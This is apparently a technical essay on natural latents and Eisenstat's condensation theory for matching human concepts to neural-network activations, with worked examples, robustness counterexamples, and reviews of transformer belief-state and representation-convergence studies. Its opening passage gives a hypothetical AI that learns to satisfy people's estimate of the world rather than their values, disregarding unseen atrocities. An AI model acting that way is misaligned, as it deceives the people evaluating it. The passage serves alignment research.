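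In one of his examples, an AI learns human preferences by showing people pictures from different possible worlds and asking them to rank the worlds. Some of these worlds contain a genocide in an obscure country. People rank such a world low when they see pictures of mass graves, but in most of these worlds the pictures don't show any. The AI concludes that people object only to genocides that appear in the news. It has learned to satisfy people's estimate of how good the world is, because it had no way to refer to what they were estimating.

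The human's world model may be wrong about how the world works, but if the AI uses its own model instead, the variables that human values depend on may not be defined there. Wentworth's extreme example is someone who values the happiness of ghosts. An accurate model of the world contains nothing that this variable could be mapped to. Trees, at the other extreme, are a pattern that recurs all over the Earth, so examining one tree reveals something about others. An alien with a very different world model could still notice this.

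*Why Care About Natural Latents?* offers the theory as a way to tell such cases apart. If a human concept is natural over parts of the world that the AI also predicts, and the AI's latent variables mediate between those parts, then the AI has the concept or something that contains it. Besides helping a researcher read a network, mappings between world models could specify what a system should pursue. The system's own goals would then have to depend on the variable that the mapping identifies. It wouldn't be enough for the system to keep track of what humans mean by "tree", as a person might keep track of what a foreign word means.

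The theory is least helpful for some of people's most strongly held values. Wentworth stresses that human values can depend on differences between things that look the same, such as a real smile and a fixed grin. If two observables are the same in both cases, neither can be used to tell the cases apart, so the difference fails redundancy over them. It could be natural over other observables, such as what the person says in private and what they do a year later, but someone would have to choose and check those observables. Wentworth also doubts that many everyday concepts each correspond to a single natural latent. He expects words like "car", "tree" and "rolling" to correspond to more complicated structures of several latent variables, which are natural over different observables, some of them only when other latents are held fixed.

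## Where the guarantee of a shared concept stops

If Alice's concept is natural over X1 and X2, every variable that mediates between X1 and X2 determines it. X1 is itself such a variable, and Wentworth and Lorell use this fact to prove that only a natural latent gives Alice her guarantee. The same fact means that the activations of Bob's network can determine her concept even if the network has only kept its input.

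### What a copy of the input can pass for

Suppose a network reads ten flips from the box of coins, X1, and forecasts the next ten, X2. Each layer receives only the output of the layer before it. If the forecasts are as good as they can be, each layer must hold all the information in X1 that helps predict X2. Each layer therefore mediates between X1 and X2, and by the theorem it determines the coin. The input layer, which is just the list of ten flips, also determines the coin. A researcher who finds that the twelfth layer determines the coin has therefore confirmed only that ten flips identify a coin, which is true regardless of the network. Many untrained networks would give the same result, because a random linear layer at least as wide as its input almost never loses information about that input.

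Checking the activations for redundancy detects a plain copy. A list of ten flips has 5.69 bits of entropy, and 4.69 bits remain once the other ten flips are known. But researchers seldom expect a whole layer to match one concept. They look for a function of the activations that does, and they can find one even when the activations are a copy. The majority of the ten stored flips meets both conditions to within about 0.01 bits. This match is real, but the researcher computed the majority from flips that the network had only stored.

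The theorem also doesn't limit how complicated the function can be. Relabeling a variable's values leaves entropies unchanged, however scrambled the new labels are. Suppose Bob's network stores the ten flips as a number from 1 to 1,024, with sequences matched to numbers at random. The number determines the coin just as well as the list did, but reading it requires a table with 1,024 entries. For 100 flips the table would need about 10³⁰ entries, and a researcher who had learned a billion of them from examples would still have to guess the next one. Wentworth and Lorell promise translation only "in principle", and leave the agents to work out which words refer to which latent variables. A trained network probably doesn't scramble its activations this badly, since its later layers have to use them. That is a reason to expect simple mappings, but it doesn't come from the theorem. Researchers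 have to decide which functions to allow, and without some limit even tests that intervene on the network can succeed with a meaningless mapping.

The guarantee also doesn't cover use, the second of Harding's conditions. Its entropies and divergences depend only on how often values occur together, so they are the same for two units that both track the coin, even if only one connects to later layers. A good forecaster has to use something close to the coin's identity somewhere, since its forecast for the next flip should be near 0.9 or 0.1 depending on the coin. Finding out which activations it uses for this requires changing them and observing the output.

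### When the two agents only nearly agree

The theorem tolerates errors in mediation and redundancy, but it assumes that Alice and Bob have exactly the same distribution over the observables, which is never true of a person and a network. *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* (Wentworth, 2024) gives an example in which a small disagreement about the observables produces a large difference between natural latents.

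A channel takes in a million random bits, X1, and puts out another million, X2. Under the distribution P₀ the channel works, so X2 is a copy of X1. Under Q₀ it is broken, and X2 is random noise unrelated to X1. Alice is nearly sure that the channel works and Bob is nearly sure that it is broken, but each leaves a chance of 2⁻⁵⁰, about one in a quadrillion, that the other is right:

P = (1 − 2⁻⁵⁰) P₀ + 2⁻⁵⁰ Q₀ (Alice)

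Q = 2⁻⁵⁰ P₀ + (1 − 2⁻⁵⁰) Q₀ (Bob)

The KL divergence between P and Q is about 50 bits in either direction. For example, P assigns a matching pair of strings about 2⁵⁰ times the probability that Q does.

For Alice, X1 is a natural latent. It mediates exactly, and she can recover it from X2 unless the channel is broken. That possibility adds an error of about 1,000,000 × 2⁻⁵⁰ bits, less than a billionth of a bit. For Bob, a constant is a natural latent. It is trivially redundant, and its mediation error is the mutual information between X1 and X2 under Q, which is also less than a billionth of a bit. So both agents have natural latents with negligible errors, but only Alice's carries any information about the world, a million bits of it.

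Larger numbers make the mismatch worse. With N bits and a mixing probability of 2⁻ᴹ, the distributions are about M bits apart, each latent is natural to within about N/2ᴹ bits, and the latents differ by N bits. If N is 2 to the power M/2, the errors shrink towards zero as M grows, but the difference between the latents grows exponentially, so no bound on that difference can be proportional to the divergence between the distributions.

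Fifty bits is a lot of evidence, but an ordinary comparison of predictive accuracy could miss it. Suppose the channel works and Bob, who has seen the input, predicts the output one bit at a time. He gives even odds for roughly the first fifty bits, then becomes convinced that the channel is copying and gets the rest right. Averaged over the two million bits in X1 and X2, his extra loss is 0.000025 bits each. Asking them how X2 depends on X1 would expose the disagreement, because Alice is almost certain that the first output bit will match the first input bit, while Bob gives even odds. Before relying on the theorem, a researcher should therefore compare the human's and the network's predictions about how the two parts are related, as well as their average scores.

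#### Possible repairs

Readers who replied to *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* questioned whether this robustness is desirable, because a short paper reporting a decisive experiment can rightly change how a neuroscientist divides up the brain. Another reader suggested that realistic agents would keep a separate set of concepts and a probability for each hypothesis, rather than look for one latent variable over the whole mixture.

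A short calculation supports the second suggestion. A variable that equals the message if the channel works and is blank if it doesn't mediates exactly under both P and Q. Someone who has seen only one end of the channel is unsure of this variable's value only because they are unsure whether the channel works. This leaves about 5 × 10⁻¹⁴ bits of uncertainty for either agent, some 20,000 times smaller than the errors above. Alice and Bob can therefore share a concept, though they disagree about how often it is blank.

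Wentworth's own repair has a similar effect and applies more generally. It draws a fresh value for each observable from that observable's distribution given all the others, and uses the collection of fresh values as the latent variable. The resulting latent's errors are always close to the best achievable. In the example, Alice's fresh values nearly always reproduce the message and Bob's are nearly always noise, so the two latents still differ by about a million bits. But what any particular value implies about X differs between the agents by only about 100 bits on average. A month after publishing the counterexample, Wentworth added a proof that a bound of this kind holds for any two distributions. The bound grows with the number of observables. He calls it mediocre, but it is usable when there are only a few observables.

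*Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* also considers replacing KL divergence with a stricter measure of closeness, which would give up the mathematics that the rest of the theory depends on, or assuming that both agents approximate one true distribution. A later work, *A Robust Natural Latent Over A Mixed Distribution*, is motivated by the question of what makes the redness of a marker the same property as the redness of a car. It proves that a latent which is robustly natural over a mixture must also be natural over each distribution in the mixture. Requiring robustness would therefore have ruled out Alice's latent X1, which is natural over her mixture but not over Q₀, where nobody could recover X1 from X2.

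None of these repairs fully restores the original guarantee when the predictions differ. This matters most for networks that predict some part of the world much better than people do, because people most need to check the concepts of those networks.

### Which natural latents matter

Another objection is that the mathematics may be correct but not useful. The world contains natural latents at every scale, far more than any agent could care about, and the definition doesn't identify the important ones. For example, a mouse has to avoid the cat every time. It gains little from knowing what all cats have in common, and it must not let patterns in the dust distract it from the cat.

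Defenders of the theory answer that latents differ in how much of the world they cover. The features that cats share are natural over millions of animals on every continent, but one cat's genome is natural only over that cat's cells. An agent that knows nothing else should expect the latent with wider coverage to matter more, and it can override this default if it learns that it lives near a particular cat. The critic replies that coverage is still a poor guide, because the most important thing about the world's cats may be their combined effect on other species rather than any feature they share.

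The critic seems right that the theorem can't establish which concepts are important, since it refers only to a distribution over observables and not to what an agent wants. This is tolerable for interpretability, because a researcher usually starts with a concept that people already care about and uses naturality to find out whether the network should have it too. It would be a bigger problem for someone who hoped to identify a network's important concepts by listing its natural latents.

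### Concepts made of parts

As the coverage reply suggests, a single natural latent does not distinguish pieces of knowledge by which things they apply to. Some of what a person knows about a garden concerns every plant in it, some concerns one bed, and some concerns one flower. Sam Eisenstat's theory of condensation, published in 2025, separates these kinds of knowledge by labelling each latent variable with the observables it helps to explain.

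In *Condensation* (2025), Abram Demski explains the theory using the example of an information desk. The clerks keep their answers in notebooks, each tagged with the questions it bears on. A visitor may ask several questions at once, and a clerk then fetches every notebook with at least one matching tag. The aim is to make the pile as light as possible for every set of questions. If everything is in one notebook, a visitor with a simple question gets more material than they need. Giving each question its own notebook means that a visitor with two related questions gets the shared material twice.

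In the mathematical version, the questions are the observables X1 to Xn, and the notebooks are latent variables. For each set A of observables there is a latent Y(A), which contributes to the observables in A and to no others. Most of these latents are usually empty. Anyone who knows all the latents that contribute to an observable must be able to work out that observable exactly. To answer a question about a set B of observables, one reads every Y(A) for which A and B overlap. The cost is the conditioned score:

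S(B) = Σ H(Y(A) | every latent whose set strictly contains A).

The sum runs over the latents one reads. Each entropy is conditional on the latents with larger sets, because a clerk who fetches a specialised notebook always fetches the more general ones too and can use them to decode it. S(B) is never lower than H(X(B)), the entropy of the observables in B. A condensation is perfect if the two are equal for every B.

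For example, suppose three boxes of flowers arrive from one grower. A fair coin flip determines whether all three contain tulips or all three contain sunflowers, and the flowers in each box are independently in bud or in bloom with equal probability. The table shows how many bits one has to read under three ways of organising this information.

| Latent variables | One box | Two boxes | Three boxes |
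|---|---|---|---|
| A full description of each box | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| One description of everything | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| The kind of flower, shared, and the stage of each box | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Entropy of the answer | 2 | 3 | 4 |

Only the third arrangement is perfect. It is also how a person would naturally describe the boxes.

#### When a condensation is perfect

*Relating Almost Perfect Condensation Conditions* splits the excess cost into two parts, neither of which can be negative:

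S(B) − H(X(B)) = D + H(latents read | X(B)).

D is a KL divergence that measures how much the latents depend on one another in ways that the latents with larger sets don't account for. The other term is the uncertainty about the latents that remains after seeing the observables in B. A condensation is perfect when both terms are zero for every B, which agrees with the two conditions Eisenstat had proved necessary and sufficient. The first is that any single observable in A must determine Y(A). The second is that, given the latents whose sets strictly contain A, Y(A) must be independent of every other latent except those whose sets lie inside A.

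The box of coins shows how closely these conditions resemble redundancy and mediation. If the coin's identity contributes to both runs of ten flips, and each run has its own latent that records the flips, then reading the latents needed for X1 takes 5.690 bits, while X1's entropy is 5.687 bits. The excess of 0.0027 bits is exactly the uncertainty about the coin after ten flips, which was its redundancy error as a natural latent.

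Eisenstat proves that any two perfect condensations of the same observables correspond, though the correspondence is between collections of latents rather than single latents. Each collection consists of Y(A) and every latent above it, meaning those with larger sets that contain A. The collection for A in one condensation determines the collection for A in the other, and vice versa.

The flower example shows why the comparison has to include the latents above. Instead of recording whether a box is in bud, Bob could record whether it is "either tulips in bud or sunflowers in bloom". Combined with the kind of flower, this gives the stage, and Bob's condensation is also perfect. But his label alone carries no information about the stage, because half the boxes with each label are in bud. A researcher who compared Alice's label with Bob's directly would therefore find no match, even though the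 labels match exactly when each is combined with the kind of flower. The kind of flower has no latent above it, so Alice's version and Bob's must match directly.

Eisenstat has a more general theorem for imperfect condensations, where some of the information in one of Alice's latents can be in neighbouring latents of Bob's. Given a somewhat larger collection of Bob's latents, enough to include most of that information, the theorem bounds how much uncertainty about Alice's collection remains. The bound grows as the observables leave more uncertainty about the latents and as latents that should be independent become more dependent.

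#### Thirty-six points in four clusters

Jeremy Gillen and Daniel Chiang illustrate condensation with 36 points on a plane. The points form four clusters, and the clusters form two groups, with the centres in each group close together. All four clusters have the same shape, which is round or stretched along one of the two diagonals.

A model that draws the points in order, each depending on all the earlier ones, can predict the data perfectly. It uses one source of randomness per point, and the randomness behind the first point affects every later point. Answering a question about all 36 points therefore involves no unnecessary reading, but a question about the last point alone also requires reading all 36 sources. Image generators typically pass one random vector through a network to produce the whole picture. Such a model does well only on questions about the whole set.

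The alternative is to have separate latents for the shape, the centre of each group, the centre of each cluster, and whatever is peculiar to each point. This does much better on most questions, but a question about a single point still requires reading the shape, even though one point reveals very little about it. If the three shapes are equally likely, the shape has an entropy of 1.58 bits. Good condensations exist when a small number of observations is enough to determine the latents behind them. The centre of a cluster comes close to this standard, because one point gives a fair idea of where it is.

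The conditioned score distinguishes these three models even though they could assign the same probabilities to the data. The best score goes to the model whose parts a person would recognise.

#### How the two theories fit together

Gillen and Chiang also prove that a natural latent is a condensation with only one shared part. Suppose Λ is natural over X1 to Xn, with a mediation error and redundancy errors of at most ε. Let Λ contribute to all the observables, and let each observable have itself as its own latent. Then, with the sum running over the observables in B,

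S(B) = H(Λ) + Σ H(Xi | Λ)
≤ H(Λ) + H(X(B) | Λ) + ε
= H(X(B)) + H(Λ | X(B)) + ε
≤ H(X(B)) + 2ε.

The second line uses mediation and the last uses redundancy, so the excess is at most twice the error. The theorem that two natural latents determine each other is a special case of Eisenstat's correspondence, because Λ has nothing above it.

Going from a condensation to natural latents requires distinguishing two kinds of redundancy. So far we have used strong redundancy, where each observable alone is enough to recover the latent. Weak redundancy requires only that the latent can be recovered when any one observable is left out, as a die's bias can be estimated from 999 of 1,000 rolls. Gillen and Chiang show that, for any chosen set of observables, the latents that contribute to at least two of those observables jointly form a weakly redundant mediator. This mediator's errors are at most ε if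 the condensation's excess cost is at most ε for every question.

Strong redundancy can fail in the cluster example. Suppose there are three batches of points, two from one cluster and the third from the other cluster in its group, each large enough to estimate a centre and a shape. The latents shared by at least two batches include the centre of the first cluster. That centre can still be estimated if any one batch is left out, but it can't be estimated from the third batch alone, so it isn't strongly redundant. The latents common to all three batches, such as the shape and the rough position of the group, are strongly redundant, but they don't mediate between the batches, because the first two also share a centre. Gillen and Chiang prove that the latents common to the whole set form an ordinary natural latent when there is no further structure shared by only some of the batches.

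A condensation can therefore contain many natural latents, each over different observables. This suits concepts like "tree" better than a single latent does. It also means that a researcher who claims to have found a concept must specify which observables the concept is about.

#### What condensation still lacks

Perfect condensations don't always exist, and Demski notes that sometimes even approximate ones don't. Suppose X1 and X2 are separate fair coin flips, and X3 records whether they match. Any two of the three are independent, so no informative variable can be recovered separately from each of two of them. A perfect condensation would need a separate one-bit latent for each observable. A question about all three would then require 3 bits of latents, although the answer has only 2 bits of entropy.

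Demski suggests using condensation in interpretability either by treating a network's activations as the observables and condensing them, or by designing networks whose structure already resembles a condensation. He warns that the theory accounts for the effort of fetching information but not the computation needed to use it. Like the natural latent theorems, it therefore doesn't distinguish a latent that a network could easily read from one that would take a very long calculation to recover. He also finds the rule for fetching notebooks artificial, and sees little to justify it apart from the theorems it makes possible.

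The theory also has a version for particular strings of data instead of probability distributions, which uses file lengths in place of entropies. *A way to think about Condensation in the algorithmic setting* describes a flaw in this version. Suppose 70% of the bits in a long random string are ones. The natural arrangement would be one shared file that records the 70% and a small file for each bit. Knowing the 70% lowers each bit's entropy to 0.88 bits, but no file can be shorter than 1 bit, so the shared file saves nothing. The best arrangement either leaves out the 70% or groups bits into larger files, so that answering a question about one bit requires reading a file that covers several. Eisenstat has an unpublished fix in which the shared file generates a probability distribution over the other files, which are then scored by the probability it gives them.

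In 2026, Eisenstat outlined the theory's next steps, starting with a weaker standard he calls almost perfect condensation. It limits the number of latents and still requires them to be approximately independent. However, a latent no longer has to be recoverable from a single observable, only from any set that includes more than k of the observables it contributes to. A die's bias can meet this condition, since a few hundred rolls are enough to estimate it. If the sets of observables that different latents contribute to also differ by more than k observables, the latents in two such condensations should match one to one. Without that separation, a small group of latents in one condensation determines each latent in the other.

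The examples that meet the new standard are still rather artificial. In one, each observation is the sum of rolls of two different dice from a large collection. *Relating Almost Perfect Condensation Conditions* shows that a low excess cost under the original score implies the new standard's reconstruction and independence conditions. The converse requires a stronger form of reconstruction, because the score also penalises questions about sets too small to identify the latents behind them.

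Ordinary visual scenes are harder. One latent might describe the overall shape of a tree and another the details of a branch. If nobody could judge the shape of the tree without seeing the branch, k has to be larger than the number of points on the branch. But k has to be small to keep the tree's latent from depending on details of the branch. Eisenstat expects the theory to work when trees are much larger than branches, but expects problems at the sizes in between. He suggests studying random walks first, where two people could summarise the same path by recording its position at different times. Their records would not match one to one, but a few entries in one would give a good estimate of each entry in the other.

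## Checking whether activations carry the shared variable

Mediation and redundancy relate a candidate variable to two observables, so a researcher can test both conditions on recorded data before deciding what the candidate means. The test has four steps.

1. Choose observables X1 and X2 that the person and the network both predict, and record many pairs of them. The concept has to vary between pairs. A million flips of a single coin would show no dependence between batches, because a bias that never changes gives one batch nothing to reveal about another.
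2. Propose a candidate C, which can be any function of the network's activations, such as the position along one direction, rounded to a few values.
3. For mediation, fit a model that predicts X2 from C, then one that predicts X2 from C and X1 together. The improvement from adding X1 estimates I(X1; X2 | C), the dependence that C leaves unexplained.
4. For redundancy, fit models that predict C from X1 alone and from X2 alone. Their average losses, in bits, estimate H(C | X1) and H(C | X2).

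An imperfect model overestimates entropy, so the redundancy errors tend to be too high, which is safe because it makes C look worse than it is. The mediation error is a difference between two losses, so it can be too low. If the model that receives X1 doesn't use it, C will look like a better mediator than it is.

The theory doesn't specify how to find a candidate, and Wentworth expects researchers to find some internal signal by any convenient method and then check whether it satisfies the conditions over some choice of variables. This works because the check doesn't depend on how the candidate was found, though anyone who tries hundreds of candidates should test the best one on fresh data. Wentworth considers it an open question whether the checks should rely on sampled data or on an analysis of the network's computation.

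If every candidate fails, either the researcher has missed the right one or no natural latent exists. *Calculating Natural Latents via Resampling* offers a way to tell, which is to test Wentworth's resampled latent, the freshly drawn values described in the previous section. That latent is always close to the best achievable, so if it fails badly, no good one exists. The post applies this test to 24 noisy measurements of one normally distributed quantity, with noise half as large as the signal. The quantity itself mediates exactly, but a single measurement lacks 2.14 bits of the information about it that all 24 contain. The resampled latent performs about equally well, with a mediation error of 0.001 bits and a redundancy error of 2.13 bits. This implies that no perfect mediator of these 24 measurements has a redundancy error below about 0.3 bits. Grouping the measurements into two sets of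 12 would help, since one set lacks only 0.49 bits of the information in both.

### Three candidates for a coin's bias

Suppose a coin's bias, its probability of landing heads, is equally likely to be 0.2 or 0.8. Someone flips the coin 11 times to produce X1 and another 11 times to produce X2. The two batches share 0.90 bits of information, but they are independent once the bias is known. Either batch alone leaves 0.051 bits of uncertainty about the bias.

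After a network reads the first batch, X1, a researcher considers three candidates for the shared variable in its activations: the majority result, the first flip, and a full copy of the batch. All three are functions of X1, so they can be recovered perfectly from it. The only test of their redundancy is whether they can also be recovered from the second batch, X2.

| Candidate | Best guess of the bias is wrong | Dependence left between X1 and X2 (bits) | Uncertainty about the candidate given X2 (bits) |
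|---|---|---|---|
| Majority of X1 | 1.2% | 0.036 | 0.134 |
| First flip of X1 | 20% | 0.635 | 0.733 |
| Full copy of X1 | 1.2% | 0 | 7.99 |

The first flip matches the bias 80% of the time, but it leaves 70% of the dependence between the batches unexplained, and the second batch provides little information about it. Testing only accuracy might therefore lead us to mistake it for the shared variable. Only redundancy distinguishes the copy from the majority. They predict the bias equally well, because the best guess from 11 flips is whichever side came up more often.

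The majority nearly meets both conditions, so the theorem can use its errors to bound how far it is from matching the bias. Given the majority, at most 0.036 + 2 × 0.051 = 0.14 bits of uncertainty about the bias remain. Given the bias, at most 0.13 bits of uncertainty about the majority remain. The true figure is 0.09 bits in both directions. These errors are noticeable for a one-bit variable, but longer batches would reduce them.

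### Two traps

A network that has read both batches would probably keep track of the total number of heads, since no other summary of the 22 flips carries more information about the bias. But the total fails mediation badly. If the total is five and the first batch had three heads, the second must have had two. Conditional on the total, the batches share 1.89 bits, more than twice as much as without conditioning. In general, conditioning on something computed from both observables can create dependence between them, and the check will then reject even an activation that carries the concept almost perfectly. The remedy is to compute the candidate from only one observable, for example by recording the activation before the network has seen X2.

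The other mistake is to treat the activation at the first batch's last position as a transformer's summary of that batch. A transformer, the type of network behind most current language models, reads a sequence of symbols, called tokens, and computes separate activations for each position. Its attention mechanism lets each position draw on all earlier positions. If X1 occupies positions 1 to 11, position 15 can draw on those flips directly, without going through position 11. The network could therefore predict X2 as well as possible even if no single position mediated between the batches.

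The mediator has to include everything that can pass from the first batch to the second, which means the activations of every layer at all 11 positions. A recurrent network passes everything through one state vector at each step, but in a transformer, information can bypass the activation at any one position. If an activation at one position fails mediation, the researcher has therefore learned little about whether the transformer has the concept. Adding more positions and layers to the candidate repairs mediation, but it makes the candidate more like a copy of the input, so redundancy matters more.

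### Belief states in transformers

Nobody appears to have published estimates of both conditions for a trained network's activations. The closest evidence comes from networks trained on artificial data whose latent variables the experimenters chose.

Most of these experiments use hidden Markov models. Such a model has a few hidden states, and at each step it emits a symbol and moves to a new state, with fixed probabilities. An observer who sees only the symbols can't be sure of the state, so the best they can do is assign a probability to each state and update these probabilities after every symbol. These probabilities make up the belief state. It contains all the information the past provides about the future, so it mediates between them. It usually isn't redundant, because an observer's earlier confidence can't be worked out from later symbols. For the coin above, the belief state after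 11 flips is equivalent to the number of heads, which distinguishes nine heads from ten even though both are evidence for the same bias. These experiments therefore test for a mediator rather than a natural latent.

*Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) describes a small transformer trained on Mess3, a process with three hidden states and three symbols. The researchers calculated the correct belief state for every input and fitted a linear regression to predict it from the 64 activations at the end of the network. Each belief state consists of three probabilities that add up to one, so it can be drawn as a point in a triangle, and the possible belief states for Mess3 form a fractal. The regression recovered this fractal from the activations. It also worked on the 80% of inputs left out of the fit, and it failed when the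 researchers shuffled the belief states among the inputs.

The fractal adds little to the evidence. It is a property of the belief states, so any activations from which the belief states can be read linearly will show it. A more serious doubt is that a network trained to predict the next symbol might represent only the next-symbol probabilities, which in Mess3 determine the belief state.

Shai and colleagues therefore used a second process, which emits two random bits, then a third that records whether they differ, and repeats. It has 36 belief states, many of which give the same prediction for the next symbol. The distances between belief states explained 95% of the variance in the distances between their representations in the network, whereas differences in next-symbol predictions explained 31%. So the network kept distinctions that would matter only for later symbols. No single layer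 contained the whole belief state, and the regression succeeded only when it used all the layers together. Someone who had tested one layer for mediation would have wrongly concluded that the belief state was missing. The theory also didn't guarantee a linear code, since another researcher had built a transformer by hand that solved the same task without representing the belief state linearly.

*Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations* (Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues, 2025) shows the attention bypass directly. The textbook way to track a belief state is to update the previous belief with the newest symbol. In the paper's transformers, which were trained on Mess3, attention instead added up a separate contribution from every earlier symbol, with weights that shrank with distance, by a factor of 0.55 per step in one case. These sums formed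 a different fractal from the belief states, and the network converted them into belief states only in its next stage. Whether a researcher finds the expected variable can therefore depend on where in the network they record activations.

#### Worlds made of parts

Human concepts describe parts of the world, so it matters whether networks represent those parts separately. In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) ran five hidden processes side by side and merged their outputs into one of 432 possible tokens. Nothing in a token revealed the parts. Tracking every combination of hidden states would take 3⁵ − 1 = 242 dimensions, while tracking each process separately would take 5 × 2 = 10. After training, 11 dimensions accounted for 95% of the variation in the activations. Larger networks with room for all 242 dimensions gave similar results.

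They then replaced some tokens with random ones. This makes an observer's beliefs about the five processes depend on one another, so tracking each process separately loses information. The networks still settled into about 10 dimensions within a few hundred training steps. They stayed there when there was little noise, but slowly expanded into more dimensions as the noise increased. So a network may hold recognisable variables that don't explain all the dependence between observables, at least for part of its training. This experiment can't show that the networks represented information beyond the next token, because each process's belief state corresponded exactly to its next output.

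*Beliefs in feedback* (Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues, 2026) studies two interacting processes, each of which takes the other's output as its input. Linear regression recovered the belief state of both from a transformer's activations, explaining at least 99.2% of the variance. Replacing the belief about one process with a belief from another sequence moved the network's predictions about 98% of the way to what the new belief implied, although such replacements did not work well for some other processes. Ehrlich and colleagues also prove that any joint sequence of two variables can be described as two agents interacting. Finding separate beliefs about two agents therefore shows that the network uses an economical description of the data, but not that the data came from two agents.

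A network can represent a variable differently in different contexts, even when the experimenters defined that variable. *How are linear representations learned?* (Yang, Saxe and Latham, 2026) studies networks whose inputs vary in shape and colour. It measures the direction in activation space from circles to squares, once for red objects and once for blue ones, and compares the two directions by the cosine of the angle between them. A cosine of 1 means the network represents shape in the same way whatever the colour. In an image network trained on pictures of simple objects, the cosine rose and fell during training and levelled off well below 1. The lower the cosine, the worse a rule for shape learned on red objects performs on blue ones. A researcher who finds a candidate in one context should therefore run the checks in others before treating it as a single variable.

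#### Large language models

In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied six open language models instead of toy networks. The models had not been trained on the processes being tested. The researchers gave each language model prompts of 20,000 letters, each generated by one of 40 hidden Markov models. The language models' predictions stopped improving after several thousand letters. The researchers then fitted a linear regression from activations to belief states on 1,000 of the last 5,000 positions and tested it on the other 4,000. In the best layer, the regression explained between 83% and 99% of the variance in belief states, depending on the language model and the process.

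These figures overstate the match. When the experimenters used sequences in which each letter was independent of the others, or depended only on the one before, regressions still recovered the belief states implied by recent letters surprisingly well for three of the four families of processes. Much of the fit must therefore come from activations recording recent letters, since a regression can compute a belief state from those letters whether or not the model has done so. Comparing fits is more informative. For most processes, the fit was better on sequences from the full hidden Markov model than on these simpler ones. In two families, the activations also predicted belief states better than the correct next-letter probabilities did. As the theory predicts, they had no such advantage in Mess3, where those probabilities determine the belief state.

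Balcells and colleagues also overwrote the belief state at the last ten positions. In the final third of the layers, this shifted the predictions towards the inserted belief, while inserting a random belief did not move them to the same target. But every belief state implies a next-letter prediction, and changing only that part of the belief state could have produced the effect. We don't yet know whether the models use the rest of it for later predictions. The experimenters also chose processes that the models could predict well, which favours the hypothesis.

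None of this work measures redundancy. An experimenter could measure it by choosing a hidden variable that stays fixed within a sequence, such as a coin's bias, recording the activations after one batch of flips, and trying to predict them from the next batch. The previous examples suggest that the next batch would not predict the full activations but might predict some coarser function of them.

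### Do separately trained networks converge?

Other evidence comes from comparing networks with one another instead of with a known latent variable. If a concept is natural, networks with different architectures and training data should tend to share it. Wentworth and Lorell argue that this convergence is the default, citing a 2024 paper by Minyoung Huh and colleagues that proposed the Platonic representation hypothesis. According to the hypothesis, as models become more capable, their representations approach a common statistical model of reality, even when some models learn from text and others from images.

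Two networks may have different numbers of activations, so researchers usually compare how each arranges the same inputs. Neighbour overlap counts how many of each input's nearest neighbours are the same in both networks. Centered kernel alignment (CKA) compares the similarities between all pairs of inputs. Huh and colleagues used neighbour overlap and found that it increased with the networks' capability.

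Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, showed that greater width or depth alone can raise such scores. To correct for this, they shuffled the correspondence between inputs and measured how high a score two networks of a given size would reach by chance. After the correction, the growth in global measures largely disappeared. Networks still agreed about which inputs were neighbours, including across text and images, but not about how far apart those neighbours were. Gröger and colleagues therefore propose a weaker "Aristotelian" hypothesis, that networks converge only on local neighbourhoods. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) points out that the measures that still showed convergence after the correction differ from the others in what they compare, as well as in whether they are local or global, so the contrast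 is hard to interpret.

The correction has itself been criticised. Researchers often report the highest score over all pairs of layers, and Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) show in *From Plato to Aristotle* that calibrating this maximum can remove the growth in CKA. They conclude that global convergence remains an open question. They also arrange criteria for agreement in a lattice, where the original hypothesis requires agreement at the top but its main evidence, neighbour overlap, is near the bottom.

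How much agreement we find depends heavily on which differences we ignore. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) argues that nobody can assess the hypothesis until its proponents specify which differences to ignore. If any linear map between networks counts as agreement, the claim becomes nearly trivial on small samples, for the same reason that a linear rule can fit random labels. Requiring identical distances is too strict, because networks of different widths trained for different purposes will generally fail that test.

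The similarity may not come from training. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026), a study of language models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, reports an average CKA of 0.864 between randomly initialised models and 0.612 between trained ones. It attributes much of the convergence to shared architecture, and finds that similarity is greatest on hard problems, where the models' reasoning fails. Size can inflate CKA, so we can't use these two numbers to determine how much networks learn in common, but they do show that a high score needs an untrained baseline before it counts as evidence of shared concepts.

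Opinions on the evidence for convergence differ widely. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) describes it as overwhelming, including for convergence with the human brain, but sees no consensus on what the representations are converging towards. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) warns that some of the apparent alignment may reflect spurious correlations, and calls for an account of how systems use their representations in tasks. The warning seems right when the goal is to match concepts, because two networks that only stored the coin flips would agree perfectly on every measure above without either having computed anything like a bias.

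Comparisons with people face the same difficulty, and we have less access to brain activity than to a network's activations. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) treats images, text and brain activity as projections of one underlying reality. On this view, if models move towards a representation that brains share as they become larger and more capable, their activations should also align better with recordings of brain activity. A positive result would favour this hypothesis over the view that networks resemble only each other. But an alignment score averages over everything a person's brain registers while they read, so a model could raise its score by tracking the topic of a passage better without representing a particular concept any better.

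## Reading a concept with a probe and ruling out correlates

Researchers usually look for a single concept in a network's activations by training a probe, a small model that predicts the concept's value from an activation. They run the network on inputs for which they know the concept's value, record the activation for each input, and train the probe on the activations and known values without changing the network. They then measure the probe's accuracy on inputs left out of its training.

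The simplest common choice is a linear probe, which Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, write as

P(z | h) = softmax(Ah + b).

Here h is the activation and z is a value of the concept, such as "noun". The score for each value is a weighted sum of the numbers in h plus a constant. A holds the weights and b holds the constants. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials.

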